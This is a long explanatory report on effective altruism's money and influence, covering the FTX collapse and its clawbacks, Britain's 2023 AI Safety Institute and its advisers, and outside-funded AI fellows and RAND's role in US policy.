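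The comparison suggests that voters will tolerate a billionaire's money behind a politician they already know. In Oregon, people knew the candidate almost entirely through advertising. A local Democratic organizer made much the same point in a reply to Eth. She said Flynn had remained an enigma despite as many as three advertisements in an hour of television. She also said federal records showed fewer than ten contributions to his campaign from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 from Oregonians to Salinas, and she called the super PAC's late attacks on Salinas false.

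That autumn a supporter of Salinas wrote *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, telling EA donors that Salinas's side had spent heavily to counter their money and now faced a rich Republican in a very tight race. The donors' spending had slightly damaged their legitimacy, because local Democrats who did not object to pandemic prevention now resented the people funding it.

Some effective altruists worried that campaigning was weakening their own standards. One reader of Snyder-Beattie's appeal thought such posts made it harder to discuss a candidate's faults honestly, and Eth noticed people treating an uncertain race as a close one because it gave them a reason to donate. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, posted in July, opposed such campaigns altogether. The argument returned in 2026, when AI money entered Alex Bores's congressional race in New York.

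### The collapse and the repayments

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to pay for Alameda's trading, his investments, political donations and charity. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by September, but an award was often a promise to pay in instalments. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica, a news organization with a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, learned that its 2023 and 2024 payments were on hold. ProPublica said it would find the money elsewhere. A student or new nonprofit that depended on a single grant had fewer alternatives.

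Those who had already received FTX money risked having to return it. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets to repay its creditors, can sometimes reclaim gifts the company made before it failed, which is called a clawback. In a 2023 settlement, the British and American arms of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Zachary Robinson, who announced the settlement in *EV updates*, said that it used either FTX's own money or funds whose original donor had agreed, so new donations would not go to FTX's creditors. He also announced that the charity would break up and its projects would become independent.

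Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, opened an inquiry into the British arm in December 2022. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that these double roles made it unclear whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. The charity had given trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest, and it had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. It had also failed to follow its own financial procedures as its income grew.

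The regulator nonetheless found no evidence that anyone had mismanaged a conflict over FTX's money or acted against the charity's interests. It said the remaining trustees had moved "diligently and quickly" after the bankruptcy. Both trustees with FTX ties resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as having "found no wrongdoing". That summarizes the verdict fairly but omits the weaknesses the regulator described over several paragraphs. The movement had let its own controls fall behind its income while advising others on how to run charities well.

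Anthropic, by contrast, had sold shares instead of accepting a gift, so it kept the cash and the estate kept the shares, which had risen in value. A judge approved their sale in February 2024, and in March the estate arranged to sell two-thirds of them to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. An Abu Dhabi investment company took $500 million of the shares, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, took about $100 million. The proceeds went towards repaying creditors. By then, with crypto prices also recovering, FTX's lawyer was telling the court that repaying customers in full was within reach.

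The charities therefore returned all the FTX money they had received in the year of the collapse, but an investment in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, continued to fund the company. Prosecutors' account would link that investment to the same misused deposits. Nothing in the sale suggests that Anthropic did anything improper.

### Who had been warned

After the collapse, MacAskill publicly expressed fury and said Bankman-Fried had betrayed him. Within about a week, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* showed that people in the movement had doubted Bankman-Fried years earlier. In March 2023, TIME published a much fuller account, based on documents from the period and interviews with seven people.

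Four Alameda executives had confronted Bankman-Fried in April 2018 and offered to buy him out. In a planning document, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to leave, and all four quit, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. According to four people who knew of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The warnings concerned dishonesty, a broken promise about ownership of the firm, and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, said that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side in a conversation she heard about from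 Mac Aulay, a close friend of hers.

Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but MacAskill kept praising him. In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk as a partner in buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

Nobody told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by an effective altruist who worked at Alameda early on, stressed that people who quit before FTX existed could not have seen how it would handle customers' deposits.

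MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions while a law firm hired by Effective Ventures was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill (2024) gave his side in *Personal reflections on FTX*, published in April 2024. He wrote that the former staff had told him Bankman-Fried was reckless and a bad manager, and had expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda flourished and leading investment firms backed FTX, he concluded that the staff had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of the critics seemed to agree, because they went on to advise the Future Fund, accept its grants or keep their savings on FTX. Some people who had left Alameda in 2018, or cut their investment in it, checked his account and called it accurate.

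One reader answered that this behaviour proved little, since anyone who stayed friendly with FTX also stayed close to its money. Another, posting as Jonas V, had estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers faced a 10% chance each year of losing their funds, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments. He had advised leaving "FTX" out of the fund's name. He told one person about these worries in detail, but the person later forgot most of them. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

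MacAskill's account explains fairly well why he did not suspect fraud, but less convincingly why he vouched for Bankman-Fried so warmly. TIME's sources said they had warned him about Bankman-Fried's honesty, while his own summary mentions recklessness and poor management. A reader asked him whether he had heard concerns about unethical behaviour.

The law firm, Mintz, conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Robinson announced that finding but withheld the rest, saying publication could expose people who had spoken in confidence and give up legal privileges. Secrecy had also delayed MacAskill's reply. He said he had a post ready in March 2023 and that Mintz came close to threatening to resign if he published it.

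Rebecca Kagan, who resigned in 2023 from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm, wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out. She considered the Mintz inquiry too narrow and asked for an outside investigation with published results. Her account is strong evidence of a loss of trust. She had seen the board's response from inside, resigned over it, and delayed explaining why because doing so would be "very costly". *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* repeated her demand in July 2024.

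Opponents of another inquiry argued that it would find little of use. One wrote that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so the movement would do better to adopt proper financial controls than to study who had heard which rumour. But several former colleagues had reported dishonesty they had seen themselves, and how the leaders judged that testimony mattered even if nobody could have predicted the crime. Another forum contributor pointed out that Effective Ventures had only one donor it could not do without, Open Philanthropy, which was close to being an insider. A university or an ordinary charity has many important donors who can demand answers after a scandal, whereas most of the people demanding answers in this case were volunteers and employees with no power to insist.

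### Which audiences lost trust

Few Americans had heard of effective altruism before or after the collapse, so most of the public had no opinion of it to change. Students, whom the movement recruited, rarely connected it with FTX. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* describes a campus survey in which 13 of the 233 students who had encountered effective altruism (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. Organizers of university groups rated their worry about how their campuses saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Only two brought up FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

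The harm was probably greater than these numbers show. A student might define effective altruism without mentioning Bankman-Fried and still think worse of it because of him, and the survey could not count people who had already decided to stay away. Still, the survey is evidence that the scandal had not come to define the movement for young people six months later.

Members reacted much more strongly. In a December 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities, about half said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, their leaders, or the community and its norms. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.99 out of 10 shortly after the collapse. By Rethink Priorities' next survey, in December 2023 and January 2024, it had slipped to 6.77. The decline was small and members were still satisfied on the whole, but one might have expected some recovery by then. The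 second survey can't show how much of the decline was due to FTX, because TIME's report, the long silence and other disputes had all come in between.

Members who prioritized nearer-term causes, such as global poverty, were more concerned on every question in Rethink Priorities' first survey than those who prioritized longer-term causes, which usually include AI. People with light ties to the movement were more likely to want major changes. One reader inferred that without reform, moderates would gradually leave, and the remaining core would be more committed and more longtermist. If that happened, AI safety could gain influence within effective altruism while the movement as a whole lost goodwill.

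The harm to AI safety itself is harder to see in the evidence. The field lost a donor who had been funding dozens of small projects, but that was a loss of money rather than trust. The surveys covered attitudes to effective altruism, its organizations and its leaders, but not whether people now doubted warnings about AI. People who had never heard of the movement could hardly have connected it to those warnings. A few insiders had less reason to separate effective altruism from AI safety, because Beckstead, MacAskill and Karnofsky had helped direct money to both. In 2026, US officials and commentators used Bankman-Fried's name against AI safety groups that had never taken his money.

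## Britain's turn to AI safety in 2023 and who advised it

In a March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the British government asked existing regulators to police particular uses of AI and argued that specific action on the large models behind products like ChatGPT would be "premature". By November, it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first state body for testing the most powerful models. It had still passed no law on those models, but it was talking about different dangers and hiring different people to study them.

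### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government originally gave the taskforce at the centre of this change £100 million for a different purpose, to secure Britain's own AI capabilities and spread the use of reliable models, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). They wrote their account, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is itself part of the AI safety field.

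In late March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, signed it, and in April he warned in the *Financial Times* of a race to "God-like AI". On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by all three, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In June, Sunak announced the summit and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which began to focus on safety.

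The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its declaration had 29 signatories, including China and the United States, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. He had said a few days before the summit that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

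### The people who advised the government

Some of the earliest warnings reached Downing Street through Henry de Zoete, a Vote Leave campaigner who had worked with OpenAI's Sam Altman in Silicon Valley and joined No 10 in 2022. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that de Zoete told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House and said they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023, Altman played Prime Minister Sunak a convincing fake of Sunak's voice.

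When Hogarth arrived that June, his department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. He advertised publicly for more such researchers. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with no connection to him, shared the call and said he seemed to take extinction risk seriously.

In September, the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report, which listed seven advisers. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and one was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The other three were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy; and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also helping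 to prepare the summit. The taskforce's outside partners included several AI safety organizations, among them the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and ARC Evals, which was part of Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. It also had partners from outside the field, such as the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

Effective altruism already had a foothold in Westminster. In *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*, the sociologist Matteo Tiratelli (2023), who had himself given away a tenth of his income since 2014, described a parliamentary group on future generations with £242,000 from donors including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Two former civil servants had set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that received over £2 million a year, much of it from Tallinn and the writer Sam Harris. A new organization called Labour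 for the Long Term had given the shadow health secretary, Wes Streeting, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The organization denied any alignment with effective altruism and would not name its donors.

### How Hogarth sold his shares

Hogarth had invested in companies his taskforce would have to examine. When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, it promised that he would divest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, updated in February 2025, lists four holdings within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He gave up any personal gain from Stability AI and sold the other three, along with shares in Faculty, an AI company outside that scope.

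The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise, including one his own decisions might cause. He agreed not to take part in buying anything from companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but stayed out of its decisions about companies within the institute's remit.

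This was a stronger remedy than Open Philanthropy had used in 2017, when it disclosed its staff's ties to OpenAI but left them in place. The rules for the other advisers were less clear. According to the taskforce's report, all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not respond when journalists asked what that meant in practice.

### Politico Europe's report and the evidence of ties

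In September 2023, Politico Europe published Laurie Clarke's investigation, *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. According to *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), an article in a Dutch weekly, the investigation found that people who warn of extinction from AI had influenced the prime minister. The investigation also raised concerns about the Alignment Research Center.

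The following month, the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens examined the taskforce name by name in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, Christiano's former housemate, had headed Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI and now advised Christiano's nonprofit. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping to plan the taskforce's work, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies, although the article does not separate research grants from personal income. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised money from two founders of DeepMind, and Bengio's institute in Montreal had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.

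The department did not reply to The Citizens' request for comment. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group Pause AI and was not one of the advisers, told van Heezik that people worried about extinction also care about AI's other dangers. He said the fight over OpenAI's leadership that November showed that safety advocates and businessmen were opponents rather than conspirators. Van Heezik did not allege a conspiracy, and pointed out that the billionaires involved were competing with each other.

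The Citizens showed that the advisers were a small, interconnected group with several possible conflicts of interest, but it did not identify a decision that any of them changed. Two of the financial ties it found were to Google rather than to EA, so a reader could as easily have concluded that industry was the main influence.

### Other explanations for the change

Effective altruists had been funding groups around Westminster for years before the March white paper, which still recommended light-touch regulation. A 2021 government strategy had proposed some future work on catastrophic risks, but only in a section near the end. The network was therefore not enough by itself to change the policy. ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, better explains the timing. It made the subject urgent for politicians who had never heard of effective altruism, and the white paper acknowledged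 that such models might require a rethink.

Sunak also had his own reasons. He knew Silicon Valley, needed economic growth, and wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit. A House of Lords committee had proposed an international AI summit in London in 2018. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept wording that described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

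Accounts of the May meeting differ on who brought up the risk of extinction. Ritchie and colleagues write that the chief executives discussed it and urged Britain to lead a summit. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed the extinction statement. That statement became public six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it early or TIME's two sources conflated separate events.

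Famous scientists also influenced the government without EA's help. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence soon after ChatGPT's launch. But two AI safety organizations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, wrote the two public statements that made such warnings hard to ignore. Hundreds of independent experts then signed them.

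Companies lobbied in opposite directions. While three laboratories were discussing extinction with Sunak, Nick Clegg, Meta's chief lobbyist, was complaining about the focus on safety. A former official remembers him saying, "You're putting people off AI."

The safety network probably had the most influence after Sunak decided to act. He needed experts quickly and the civil service had almost none, so the government turned to people who had spent years on catastrophic risk. Different advisers might have produced a summit about jobs, discrimination or copyright.

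### The objection that extinction crowded out present harms

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told van Heezik that superintelligence gave technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation by shifting attention from current problems to possible future ones. Sunak's programme fitted this description in one respect, because it promised research but no new rules. His technology minister cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's new offices in Britain as a sign that the approach was working.

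Before the summit, trade unions and human rights groups protested that it had marginalized the communities and workers most affected by AI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later argued that fears about extinction had drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. Writers with little interest in regulating AI also made a version of the complaint. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, published by spiked in 2023, declared that "The weirdos have captured Westminster."

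The government dropped one group that worked on present harms. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that ministers had dismissed eight experts who advised on how public bodies used algorithms. A former member told Computer Weekly that the department wanted to consult outside advisers more flexibly. The same person complained that the government had long neglected the work, and said that the March white paper, published before ministers took up extinction risk, had failed to promote a 2021 standard for disclosing public bodies' use of algorithms.

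The main weakness in the crowding-out argument is that Britain had chosen light regulation of present harms before its turn to safety and did not regulate extreme risks afterwards, so one set of rules did not replace another. The taskforce had also hired a group to help it test AI's social effects, and the government wrote in the institute's founding document that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today". The critics had a stronger case about attention and access. The prime minister had limited time for AI in 2023 and gave much of it to the chief executives, while the unions were writing letters.

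Not all the safety advisers shared the companies' interests. Proposals for "frontier" regulation would have applied only to the few firms building the largest models, although critics feared that such rules could concentrate power in those firms. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who spent much of her time advising British officials, told TIME she was "somewhat skeptical" of the benefits companies promised in return for being allowed to push ahead.

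### What the institute could do

The AI Safety Institute began with about ten times the budget of its US counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three advanced models that were not yet public, for abilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. It hired from the companies whose models it was testing. Jade Leung, for example, took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI and become the institute's chief technology officer.

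The institute's access to models depended on the companies' goodwill. British officials first asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the companies refused. Officials dropped the request, conceding in private that it had been a mistake, and settled for testing the models through a chat interface. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. TIME reported that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them.

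Labour won the July 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced them a year later. In February 2025, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in an announcement headed "Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth". The new name dropped "safety", a word closely identified with the AI safety movement. The institute's work continued, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

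### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In September 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted jobs taken by former ministers, sent Sunak its advice on his plan to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found no sign that Sunak's job at Anthropic was a reward. He had met the company at the May 2023 roundtable but never one-to-one, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. But the committee wrote that his policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic", and that hiring a former prime minister could appear to buy unfair access to government.

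It therefore set conditions for two years from his last day in office. Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on government contracts, and he had to confine himself to strategy, economics and geopolitics. He could also never use privileged information from his time as a minister. He had left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits expired in July 2026, about ten months after they were set.

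Sunak made AI safety a national cause as prime minister and later went to work for Anthropic, a company that markets itself on safety. This makes his motives easier to question, though it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced him in 2023. Dunn listed the job among examples of a "well oiled" revolving door between the industry and public power.

### Whether the institute earned trust

By 2026, the institute had won over several audiences. The companies kept giving it early access to their models, and *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) called it the only non-US body to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so this praise came partly from within the field. Dunn's opinion is more telling because he described the institute as "still regarded as a global leader" in an article where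 he accused AI companies of capturing Westminster.

Governments of both main parties also kept funding it. In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, Andy Burnham's government promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Most of this is evidence of credibility. Ministers and companies believe the institute's tests are competent. The institute also has a better claim to influence than the private network that supplied many of its early staff, because the ministers responsible for it answer to Parliament. Leung made this argument to TIME, saying that only governments were "really legitimate sources" of the decisions at stake.

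Trust from the companies is less reassuring, since it is easier for them to welcome an institute that cannot force them to do anything. Civil-society critics have not obviously changed their minds about the movement behind the institute. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepted that long-term risks deserve attention but argued that longtermism and EA receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

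In Parliament, concern about advanced AI has spread well beyond the 2023 advisers. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, which his government rejected. On 30 November, Burnham nonetheless called for an international agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The same day, the institute published a letter to Burnham from its two directors, one of them Henry de Zoete. De Zoete had privately brought the companies' warnings to No 10 when he first joined it in 2022.

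## Funded advisers and think tanks in Washington, 2022 to 2024

Outside donors paid many of the people who advised Congress on AI, whereas the British government appointed its own AI safety advisers. Congressional offices relied on these donors because they could not afford enough experts themselves. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house team of scientific advisers, in 1995, and staff budgets had tightened since. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that by late 2023, hundreds of fellows across the federal government were paid by sources outside the government.

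The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022, supplied a small share of these fellows. It specialized in AI and biotechnology, so some of its fellows worked for the legislators deciding how to regulate AI.

### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that CSET had found it risky to hire technical experts who had never worked in policy, and that hardly any programmes existed to train them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first class of fellows. Zwetsloot ran the project as a consultant until he set up a separate nonprofit.

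Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid test. Those chosen take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then approach the congressional offices, agencies and think tanks that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Each host decides whom to accept. Once a fellow starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host supervises the work, usually for one or two years. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. The standard rate for the class starting in 2027 is $130,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

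The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people to work in Congress or federal agencies, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the October 2023 article in which Bordelon brought Horizon to wide attention. Senate rules require supervisors to tell the ethics committee who is paying an outside-funded fellow, and how much, if the fellow works there for more than four weeks. The rule does not cover the paying organization's donors, so a Horizon fellow's supervisor would have to name Horizon but not its donors.

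The public can identify only some of those donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million, nearly half the recorded total, came from unidentified donors through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage accounts that let wealthy people give without being named. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, as fundsforNGOs notes, and turns away donors who want to influence particular policies.

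### Politico's portrait of the network

Bordelon found Horizon fellows in more than a dozen posts. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September.

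The article also described Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks, especially the RAND Corporation, which has advised the US government since the 1940s. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had previously led CSET, could spend both grants at his discretion.

Bordelon presented the fellows and grants as parts of a "sprawling web", closely aligned with effective altruism, that was steering Washington's attention towards the most extreme dangers of AI. One of his sources, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, compared it to the network built by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt's network was a precedent. According to an earlier Politico report discussed in *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), his philanthropy had indirectly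 paid an official in the White House science office who later became its chief of staff.

The offices that answered Bordelon defended their fellows or played down the fellows' role in AI policy. Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides always supervised his fellow and that the senator decided policy. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. That hire suggests that the people who worked with the fellow were satisfied, because the committee had to pay for it, whereas a senator's press office would be expected to defend the senator's staff.

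### RAND and Biden's executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. In December, Bordelon reported that RAND played a key part in drafting the order. His sources were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*.

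RAND acknowledged that it had helped, but accounts differed on how much it had written. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. RAND's spokesperson described initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. A RAND spokesperson later said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order.

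Many of the order's ideas were public before Biden signed it. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, testified to a Senate panel in September. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, complained that the order contained all six of the recommendations in that testimony. His complaint also shows that RAND had argued for those measures publicly, under its own name, almost six weeks before the signing. The public didn't know that RAND staff were also writing draft text for the White House.

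In a passage quoted by Liberty Nation, Bordelon's source, a researcher, objected that RAND had turned "technical assistance" into an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own. Think tanks routinely propose policies, however, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND's spokesperson replied that the organization's purpose was to conduct and share research.

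The reporting requirements matched Open Philanthropy's priorities, but that doesn't show that its grants changed RAND's conclusions. Open Philanthropy may have funded people who already agreed with it. Even so, its money could help them spend more time on the subject and reach more officials than researchers with other priorities can.

Some RAND employees also worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Bordelon. Their concern is better evidence of lost trust than criticism from RAND's rivals, because employees depended on RAND for their jobs and had reason to protect its reputation. Nobody has published a count of how many employees shared the concern.

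The policy gain lasted less than 15 months after Biden signed the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The charge of a hidden agenda

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly independent foundation.

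Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. Zwetsloot said the fellowship had no policy goals and did not select for belief in long-term AI risk. But in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

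Horizon's website listed its fellows' names, hosts and backgrounds, and Bordelon used it to identify several placements. Horizon was less open about its funding. Zwetsloot would not tell Bordelon what share came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on fellows since its first grant. The programme was not secret, but legislators deserved to know how much one donor was paying towards their advisers.

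The strongest evidence of concealment concerns RAND. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott wanted privacy because the plan wasn't final. People in Washington do circulate drafts privately, but that explains withholding the text better than it explains withholding the author's name.

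### The charge that linked companies would benefit

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not draft laws or educate legislators on issues where their backers might benefit. He considered Horizon's arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

By 2023 those ties went beyond the OpenAI grant and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Matheny had just joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its directors. In 2016, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

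Critics worried most about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could comply with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the leaders. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, answered that the rules would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not on start-ups, because they were building less dangerous systems. Both could be right, since a rule that applied only to the largest models would spare most small firms but could still stop one from growing into a competitor. The effect would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold.

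The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners". Congress never passed a licensing requirement. Bordelon showed that the network's backers had an interest in AI companies, but he did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to benefit one of those companies.

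The people concerned denied any financial motive. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He no longer stood to profit personally, but the charity would still benefit if Anthropic succeeded.

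### The charge that present harms lost attention

Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought the focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, described a fear that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention.

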